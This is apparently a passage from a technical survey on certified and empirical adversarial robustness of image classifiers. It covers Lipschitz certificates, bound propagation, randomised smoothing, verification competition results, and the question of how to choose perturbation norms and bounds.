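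A model's certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which there is a certificate of at least ε. It can be too low but never too high, so for any model

certified accuracy(ε) ≤ robust accuracy(ε) ≤ accuracy under attack(ε)

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently misclassifies a photograph, a certificate guarantees only that it will give the same wrong answer for every perturbation within the bound. They also note that a model can be robust even if no one can prove it.

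### Lipschitz bounds

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by a distance s never moves its output by more than L·s. If a classifier's scores have such a constant, and both distances are l_2 lengths, no perturbation smaller than

r = margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. The margin shrinks fastest when the correct score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount, a. The list of scores then moves by √2·a while the margin falls by 2a, which is where the √2 comes from. With L = 1, a margin of 0.71 is enough to certify the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 0.5.

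The first-order estimate of the minimal distance can be too large because it uses only the gradient at x. L limits the steepness everywhere, so r never exceeds the minimal distance.

The certificate takes a single forward pass once the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. But computing L exactly is NP-hard (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025), so researchers multiply the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers instead. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

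The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's true constant because different layers stretch the input in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, but together they leave the input unchanged. For ten layers alternating this way, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is 1, so the certified radius is about a thousand times smaller than the true constant would give.

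Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, mostly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Some add a penalty to the training loss that makes the weights approximately orthogonal. Others compute the weights with a formula that always gives a layer with constant 1, or update them so that they stay orthogonal. The training loss must also push margins above √2·ε, because otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

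*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. Its best CIFAR-10 model, trained partly on generated images, has 92.7% clean accuracy. The model's certified accuracy is 81.7% at an l_2 bound of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). Both bounds are below the usual 0.5. On ImageNet, a model trained for the 36/255 bound has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and another trained for a bound of 1.0 has 41.0% and 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz model in the paper's comparison has 14.2% certified accuracy at 1.0. That bound is only a third of the usual one for ImageNet.

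The method also limits the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers, which transformers are built on, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Bound propagation computes bounds on each layer's outputs for all points in the ball around one input, whereas a Lipschitz constant describes the whole network. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives each value a lower and an upper bound. Under an l_∞ bound, the input intervals run from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. The method uses these to compute intervals for the first layer's neurons, then continues layer by layer up to the scores. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, no perturbation within ε causes an error.

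These intervals are usually too wide because they ignore how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose the attacker can change one coordinate by δ, between −1 and 1, and the margin is

0.2 + ReLU(δ) − 0.5δ

where ReLU(δ) is δ if δ is positive and 0 otherwise. The true minimum is 0.2, at δ = 0. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest value of each term separately, 0 for the ReLU and −0.5 for the last term, and gets −0.3. The ReLU is 0 only if δ is at most 0, while the last term is −0.5 only if δ is 1, so the two can never occur together.

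Linear relaxation preserves some of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Any line kδ with k between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(δ), so the margin is at least 0.2 + (k − 0.5)δ. The resulting lower bound is still −0.3 when k is 0 or 1, but it is 0.2 when k is 0.5. Because 0.2 is positive, no perturbation within the bound succeeds. α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, uses gradient ascent to search for slopes that raise the lower bound.

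In a large network, often no set of lines is tight enough to prove that the margin is positive. The program can then use branch-and-bound, which picks a ReLU and treats its two cases separately. In the example, the margin is 0.2 − 0.5δ when δ is negative and 0.2 + 0.5δ when it is positive, so it never falls below 0.2. Branch-and-bound drops each branch whose lower bound is positive and splits the others further. It stops when no branches remain or when it finds an actual perturbation that fools the model.

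Researchers call branch-and-bound a complete method because it always reaches an answer if given unlimited time. But each split can double the number of branches, so 30 undecided ReLUs can produce about a billion branches. An incomplete method, such as a single pass of interval bounds, may fail to prove robustness even when the model is robust.

Verifiers do especially badly on networks trained only on attacked images. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that, despite years of progress, they fail to certify such networks in a reasonable time. Developers who want certificates therefore include the bounds in the training loss. Oddly, the loosest bounds, plain intervals, work best, apparently because they make the loss smoother and easier to minimise. The most successful recent methods combine an interval loss with a loss on attacked images.

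### The verification competition

An annual competition has compared verification programs on shared problems since 2020. The problems include l_∞ robustness of image classifiers and other safety properties, such as those of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026.

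α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track it solved 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a program that its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written by prompting an AI), came a close second with 3,108.

The results also show that a certificate is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 programs gave answers that the organisers recorded as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. One set of test problems contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding, so a claimed proof where one exists reveals a bug in the program. In the longer term,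 the organisers want programs to output proofs that others can check.

Another difficulty is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, so an input very near the decision boundary can change class from one machine to another. In 2026 the organisers evaluated every counterexample in the same software environment. If the outputs missed the requirement by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against a rival's proof.

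### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f without analysing the network's interior. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker must move x to change g's answer.

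Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the leading class, A, and p_B the probability that it assigns one to the runner-up, B. A perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues looked for the f with these probabilities whose probability of returning A would fall most under this shift. For two classes, it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Only the noise along δ then affects its output, and that noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

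Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. In the worst case, the boundary of A's region is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A perturbation of l_2 size s brings it closer by s, so the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ)

By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ). A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ. Solving for s gives the certified radius:

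R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. For a perturbation of l_2 size 0.5, class A still has a probability of at least 91% under the noise, and class B has at most 9%. At 1.16, the two classes are tied in the worst case. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, with a typical l_2 length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

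The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot justify a larger radius. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so a developer who certifies g and then deploys f without the noise has no guarantee.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by classifying many noisy copies of each image, for example 10,000. It uses the vote count to calculate a lower limit for p_A that is correct with a chosen confidence, then uses that limit in the formula. If a developer allows a 0.1% chance of error per image, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

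The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower limit for p_A is only about 0.9993. With p_B at most 1 − p_A, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise it to only about 1.9.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at the usual bound of 3.0 was 12%.

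Later work has reduced this trade-off. One approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before f classifies the image, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) develops it further. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose a noise level for each image and certify that choice too. Their method needs about 60% more computation and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 by 17.1% relative to earlier work.

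*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes HyCAS, a related randomised method that reaches a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4% in 2026. But LipNeXt's certificates have no chance of statistical error, and each takes one forward pass instead of thousands.

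### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

If researchers attack and certify the same model in the same norm and at the same ε, its true robust accuracy must lie between the two results. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) provide such pairs for l_∞ in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained teacher networks on attacked images, then used them to help train student networks of the same design, adding an interval loss to make the students easier to verify. They attacked both sets of networks with AutoAttack and verified them with α,β-CROWN.

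| Data set and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

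For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, the gap is only 0.85 percentage points, so AutoAttack missed errors on at most 85 of the 10,000 test images. This is reassuring about the attack, although it might do worse on networks not trained to be easy to verify.

The teacher's gap at the same bound is about 42 points. Either AutoAttack missed many errors or the verifier could not prove robustness that exists, and we cannot tell which from these two numbers alone. The zeros are also rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues tried only ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and verified none. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

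A higher certified accuracy therefore does not prove that a model is more robust. The student's robust accuracy at 8/255 cannot exceed 36.69%, so the teacher is more robust unless AutoAttack overestimated the teacher's robust accuracy by more than five points. However, only the student has a proof of its robustness.

The same problem arises in comparing two networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy at an l_∞ bound of 2/255 and a wider version with 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of images for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider one. If all the undecided images are robust, the wider network has the higher robust accuracy, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%.

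*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses attacked accuracy as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify, so the gap between attacked and certified accuracy shows how much a better verifier might still gain. If an attack pushes accuracy below the certified figure, the verifier or the evaluation must contain a mistake or, with smoothing, a certificate must be false. These comparisons require the attack and the certificate to use the same norm. HyCAS's certificates are for l_2, but the reported attacks are in l_∞, so the difference between those results does not measure how loose the certificates are.

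### What certificates cost and cover

Complete verification takes a lot of computation, even for networks trained to make it easier. In the competition report's test of certified training, 2,994 of 60,000 cases across six networks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Running those cases one after another would take almost 35 days. The vision transformers in the competition had just two or three layers and clean accuracies of about 60%, and they were tested with a bound of only 1/255.

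Certified models also lose more clean accuracy than models that resist attacks without a proof. In *VanillaBench* (2026), ordinary CIFAR-10 models reach 99.44%, and models trained to resist l_∞ attacks at 8/255 reach between 82% and 94%. Melis and colleagues' student for that bound reaches 53.69%. SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network, has the highest certified accuracy in their comparison, 40.39%, and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. These networks differ in size and training data, so certification does not account for the whole difference. But the student is almost 20 points less accurate than its teacher, which has the same design.

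A certificate in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. An l_2 radius of R guarantees robustness to l_∞ changes of up to R/√d, because a change of that size in all d coordinates has an l_2 length of exactly R. The radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example therefore covers l_∞ changes of up to about 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, a radius of 1.0 covers only 0.66/255, and covering the usual l_∞ bound of 4/255 would take an l_2 radius of about 6.1. Conversely, an l_∞ certificate at 8/255 covers l_2 perturbations only up to 0.031.

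Each certificate applies to only one input. A certified accuracy of 35.84% means that the verifier proved robustness for that share of the test images, but it does not establish robustness for any other image. A user can compute a certificate for each new image, which is quick with a Lipschitz network but impractical if verification takes 1,000 seconds. That certificate shows that no perturbation within the bound changes the prediction, but it cannot show that the prediction is correct, because the user does not know the true label.

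## Choosing the norm and the bound

A certificate guarantees the same answer for every image in the ball, which is useful only if that answer is right for all of them. That depends on the norm and ε, which researchers have to choose before they run an attack or attempt a proof.

### Where the usual bounds came from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued early on for l_∞, based on the limited precision of digital images. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, because whether a viewer notices a perturbation depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change to any one pixel.

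Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a different argument, that a good norm should put a noisy copy of an image closer to the original than an image of another class. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels. The closest pair in l_1 was a 7 and a 9, which were 19.9 apart in that norm, 3.21 in l_2 and 0.996 in l_∞. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.25 would leave it easy to read, but the noisy 7 would be 196 from the original in l_1, 7.0 in l_2 and 0.25 in l_∞. Only l_∞ puts the noisy 7 closer to the original than the 9 is. Goodfellow added that l_0 and l_1 can do better in other examples.

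Neither argument leads to a bound of 8/255. *Auto-ART* credits Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper with making that bound the standard for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues call the l_∞ ball a natural notion of perturbation that others had already studied, and leave better notions of visual similarity to future work. They do not test what people see when pixels change by eight grey levels. Later researchers used the same bound to compare their results, and RobustBench adopted it.

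Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, write that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at some perturbed images. This is weak evidence because a robustness claim covers every perturbation in the ε-ball, and the images show only that the perturbations one attack found left the class unchanged.

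### Perturbations that change the class

If ε is large enough, an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 without leaving the ball. Robust accuracy is calculated by comparing every answer with the original label, so a model that still answers "3" counts as right even though it is now wrong, and one that correctly answers "5" counts as fooled.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built such images from MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest digit from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used the difference between the two to alter the test digit within the bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration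 succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels (average for successes) | Program | 55% |
| l_∞ of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| l_∞ of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| l_∞ of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| l_∞ of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The raters almost never disagreed about unaltered digits, so the alterations caused the new labels. The hand-made results show that the program missed many possible class changes, at least at 0.4. Its success rates therefore underestimate how many digits can change class within each bound.

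Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l_∞ bound of 0.4. The model gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 images at that bound, but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made images. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep labels that people considered wrong.

Models that were more robust in the usual sense tended to do worse on these images. Among the 21 digits that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while one adversarially trained at that bound agreed on none. That is a small sample, but when the researchers trained a series of networks with bounds from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training bound rose, and even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

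MNIST makes this kind of excessive robustness easy to achieve. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a model that first rounds each pixel to one or the other ignores almost any change smaller than 0.5. But people can read a faint grey stroke, and a few such strokes are enough to turn one digit into another.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the l_∞ distance from each image in four data sets to the nearest training image with a different label. The data sets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

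| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | ε used in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

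Every distance between images of different classes is more than 2ε, so the balls around these images do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that, in that case, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class containing the nearest point. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation of size s changes each of these distances by at most s, so the cat class is still the nearest as long as s is below r.

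For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual bound of 8/255. The proof doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier, because the construction requires knowing every point that belongs to each class. It does show that conflicting labels among the existing images don't prevent robustness at 8/255.

The MNIST results of the two studies are compatible because they concern different images. Images of different classes in the data set are at least 0.737 apart, so the proof shows that a classifier can be robust on them up to about 0.368. Tramèr and colleagues found, for many of these digits, an image within 0.3 that people read as a different digit. These images are not in the data set, so they do not affect the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The classifier in the proof would label them all with the original digit, so it would have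 perfect robust accuracy and still mislabel them.

### Human accuracy at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that changes of class matter even at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 bound, which is about a tenth of the MNIST bounds of 0.3 and 0.4. They trained the network that leads the RobustBench table, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and examined the 2,629 test images on which the attack succeeded.

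Three members of the research team labelled the perturbed images and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the perturbed images. On average, the people were right about 64% of the time on the perturbed images, about 25% lower than on the originals. If the people and GPT-4 had labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, the people's accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46% and GPT-4's would have been 85.31%.

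Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network, and the image often clearly showed an object of that class. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

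The result does not show that attacks at 8/255 reduce human accuracy to 90%. The attack searched for errors by the network, and an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further. The raters also got 11% to 15% of the unaltered images wrong, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a relative one. Those mistakes are enough to account for three or four of the ten points by which accuracy fell short of 100%. Three raters from the research team are also a very small sample, and many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels.

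The count of 727 could also be too low. It excludes images on which the network withstood the attack, but some of those may also have points within 8/255 that show another class. If the network kept its answer at such a point, it would be wrong, but AutoAttack would not report an error.

The researchers also predicted from many training runs that robust accuracy at this bound would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect training data. This agrees with the human figure. However, the prediction extrapolates from models below 75%, and the human figure depends on the assumption about the other 7,371 images, so the close match may be partly luck.

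These results are also consistent with the distances between CIFAR-10 images. An image within 8/255 of a horse photograph can look like a deer, even though no deer photograph in the data set is that close. If 7% of the test images can become invalid, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most about 93% at this bound. Current models score about 74%, so most of their errors are still genuine.

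Perturbations that change an image's true class matter more as models become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perturbations computed on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. Perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily, because attacking such a network often requires changing features that people also use. The share of attack successes that are invalid because the true class changed should therefore be small for an undefended model and larger for the best defended ones.

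They suggest leaving the invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. This helps show how far the network is from human performance. But the list of invalid images comes from attacking one network, and an attack on another would produce different images, so a fair leaderboard would need human raters for every new entry. Lowering ε would be simpler, but it would also exclude many harmless changes that a good classifier should withstand.

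### Where size and visible change come apart

Some changes that people barely notice are very large in every l_p norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples, each a CIFAR-10 picture that was slightly rotated and shifted. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates changed. The change had an l_2 size of at least 15.83 and an l_∞ size of at least 0.87, each roughly 30 times the usual bound. The pictures still clearly showed a dog and a horse, but a network labelled them a cat and a truck.

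A colour shift has the same effect on a smaller scale. Raising every red value in a CIFAR-10 image by 20/255 gives the image a slightly warmer tint. This change has an l_∞ size of 20/255, an l_2 size of 2.5 and an l_1 size of 80. It exceeds the three usual bounds by factors of 2.5, 5 and nearly 7, although the image still shows the same object.

A change can also be small in some norm but obvious to people. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online for three experiments, one each for l_0, l_2 and l_∞. Each person labelled 25 pictures of one kind: unaltered, altered to fool a network, or altered to fool both a network and people. The l_0 experiment used 75 MNIST digits. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels (roughly 31 of 784) to mislead people, only 3% of the answers were correct. Earlier attacks had used changes of comparable size. The 31-pixel figure is close to the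 figure of about 26 in Tramèr and colleagues' study, which used a different method.

Sharif and colleagues stress that the perturbations in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible. Their experiment shows that the bound does not guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible, because it also permits changes designed to mislead people.

On larger photographs, the l_2 norm can give the same size to very different changes. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture, a change with an l_2 size of 19, and found that random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A size of 19 is more than six times the usual ImageNet bound of 3.0, so the example does not discredit that bound, but covering a smaller object would take a smaller change. They also cite work in which an l_∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is another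 ImageNet class. Research on transfer attacks often uses that bound.

Other measures of distance may do better. Sharif and colleagues discuss structural similarity (SSIM), an image-quality score that agrees with human judgement better than l_p norms do. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure would solve the classification problem. If a distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, we could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled image.

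When the norm is an imperfect measure of whether a change matters, choosing ε involves a trade-off. Suppose the smallest change that alters an image's true class has size 0.3, while some harmless changes have size 0.5. If ε is 0.2, a model can pass the test and still fail on those harmless changes. Raising ε to 0.5 includes them, but a model can then pass only by giving the wrong answer for the change that alters the class.

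### Norms between l_1 and l_2

Almost all of this research uses the l_p norm with p = 0, 1, 2 or ∞, but the formula allows any value of p. Eilers and colleagues tested values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and concluded that those between 1.3 and 1.5 were best. They wanted perturbations that are both sparse, with most of the change in a few pixels, and smooth, with similar changes in neighbouring pixels. Earlier work had linked both properties to how visible a perturbation is.

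They attacked nine kinds of network on four collections of images. To make the norms comparable, they chose ε separately for each network, data set and value of p so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They calculated two scores for sparsity and three for smoothness. One sparsity score is 0 if every coordinate changes equally and 1 if only one coordinate changes. One smoothness score measures how little blurring changes a perturbation.

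Smoothness increased with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between p = 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was near 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, though one adversarially trained transformer averaged 1.7.

Eilers and colleagues did not show the images to people, so the study does not establish that perturbations with p near 1.4 are harder to see. The method also favours values in the middle of the range, because it rescales every score to run from 0 to 1 and then picks the p at which the lowest score is highest. When some scores rise with p and others fall, that point is almost certain to lie between the ends. The attack algorithm also affected the results, since the different one they had to use at p = 1 produced less sparse perturbations than the main one did at p = 1.01. The study also leaves out l_∞,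 the most widely used norm. It is good evidence that p = 1 and p = 2 are not special for sparsity and smoothness, but a weak reason to change the norm in robustness tests.

### Robustness in one norm and in another

A model can be robust in one norm and fragile in another because the balls of different norms contain different perturbations. The next table gives robust accuracies that Scionis and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at the usual bounds, using their largest ensemble of attacks.

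| Norms used in training | l_1, 12 | l_2, 0.5 | l_∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ (model C4) | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| l_∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| l_2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| l_1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| l_1, l_2 and l_∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| l_0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

C4 is one of the best models against l_∞ attacks, and it also does well against l_2 attacks. An l_2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by about 2.3/255, well below the limit of 8/255 used in C4's training. But an l_1 attack with a bound of 12 can change a few coordinates by most of their range, far more than that limit allows. It lowers C4's accuracy to 9.5%, about the same as always giving the same answer.

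The two ResNet-18 models give the fairest comparison because they share a network design and come from the same developers. Training against l_2 instead of l_∞ attacks lowered robust accuracy by 13.4 percentage points under l_∞ but raised it by 11.8 under l_2 and 39.2 under l_1. Choosing by the l_∞ column alone would favor the l_∞-trained model, which almost any l_1 attack can defeat.

Training in l_∞ does not always have this result. Two ImageNet models in the same study were trained only against l_∞, and their robust accuracies at an l_∞ bound of 4/255 were fairly close, at 51.3% and 45.3%. At the usual l_1 bound of 40, their robust accuracies were 40.7% and 8.1%. Robustness to other norms therefore depends on more than the training norm, and evaluators have to measure it for each model.

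### Training against several norms

A developer who wants robustness in several norms can train on perturbations from all of them. The model in the table that was trained this way has more even results, but it trails the best specialist in each column. It is 11.4 points behind the l_1 model in l_1, 18.2 points behind the l_2-trained ResNet-18 in l_2, and 21.4 points behind even the weaker of the two l_∞ models in l_∞. These models differ in more than their training norms, so multi-norm training probably does not account for all of the difference.

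If an attacker can choose among the three norms for each image, a model's accuracy can be no higher than the lowest figure in its row. That limit is 36.0% for the multi-norm model and 43.6% for the l_2-trained ResNet-18. The multi-norm model has the lower limit even though it was trained against all three norms, but only a test that combines the norms image by image could show which model is more accurate against such an attacker.

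Multi-norm training also takes more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Running a separate attack for each of three norms would roughly triple that. The training attacks may also work better in some norms than in others. On MNIST, training against gradient attacks in three norms can produce a model that masks its gradients in l_1 and l_2, so that it appears robust in those norms but isn't.

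Worst-case robustness falls when the attacker can choose from more kinds of perturbation. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved. How much this result matters depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, because a large enough perturbation can reduce any classifier's accuracy to chance.

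*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that no single, easily defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough. Models trained against l_∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. Attackers have also used printed eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which are hard to describe mathematically.

### Whether real attackers make small changes

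In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether small perturbations are a security problem. They examined the scenarios that papers on adversarial examples use as motivation and found little reason in them for an attacker to start from a given input and change it imperceptibly. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can write a new message and does not need it to resemble any particular legitimate one.

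In their 2019 guide to evaluating robustness, Carlini and colleagues accept that real attackers often have more freedom than l_p bounds allow. They defend the bounds because a precise, limited threat model lets everyone agree on whether an attack followed the rules, which makes a robustness claim testable. They also argue that a model that fails against small l_p changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker.

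Testability is a strong argument for norm bounds. Athalye and colleagues could not have refuted published defences if the papers had claimed only to resist "realistic" attacks.

If small l_p changes can defeat a model, so can a realistic attacker who can make all the same changes and knows as much about the model. Someone who uploads image files to a classifier with public weights is such an attacker, except that they must use whole grey levels. Extra freedom, such as being able to rotate the picture, can only help them. If the model has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, they can defeat it on every image.

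Some attackers have fewer options than the l_p attacker. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot set each pixel, because the network sees the sticker through a camera, at varying angles and in varying light. Keeping the model secret can limit an attacker even more. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained model, transfer attacks missed most of the errors that AutoAttack found with full access.

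The inference also assumes that the recorded failures are real. Of the 2,629 failures of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, 727 (28%) involved images that no longer clearly showed the labelled object, so they are not evidence that the network would fail in practice. "Almost certainly" is therefore fair for undefended models, which make errors on clearly recognisable images at tiny bounds, but less convincing for the remaining failures of the most robust models.

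Even where it holds, the inference works in only one direction. Robustness to small l_p changes is little evidence of robustness to rotations, stickers or a knocked-over sign. Gaining it can even make a model less secure against the simplest attacker, who submits ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong. This attacker would need about 180 photographs on average against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 models, which have an accuracy of 99.44%, but only about 16 against the leading robust model, which has a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

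A bound is easiest to justify when it measures something that limits the attacker, as the number of added keywords did in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment. For photographs, an l_p bound stands in for human judgement, so a developer who adopts 8/255 for a new kind of image would need to check that human raters still give the perturbed images the same labels.
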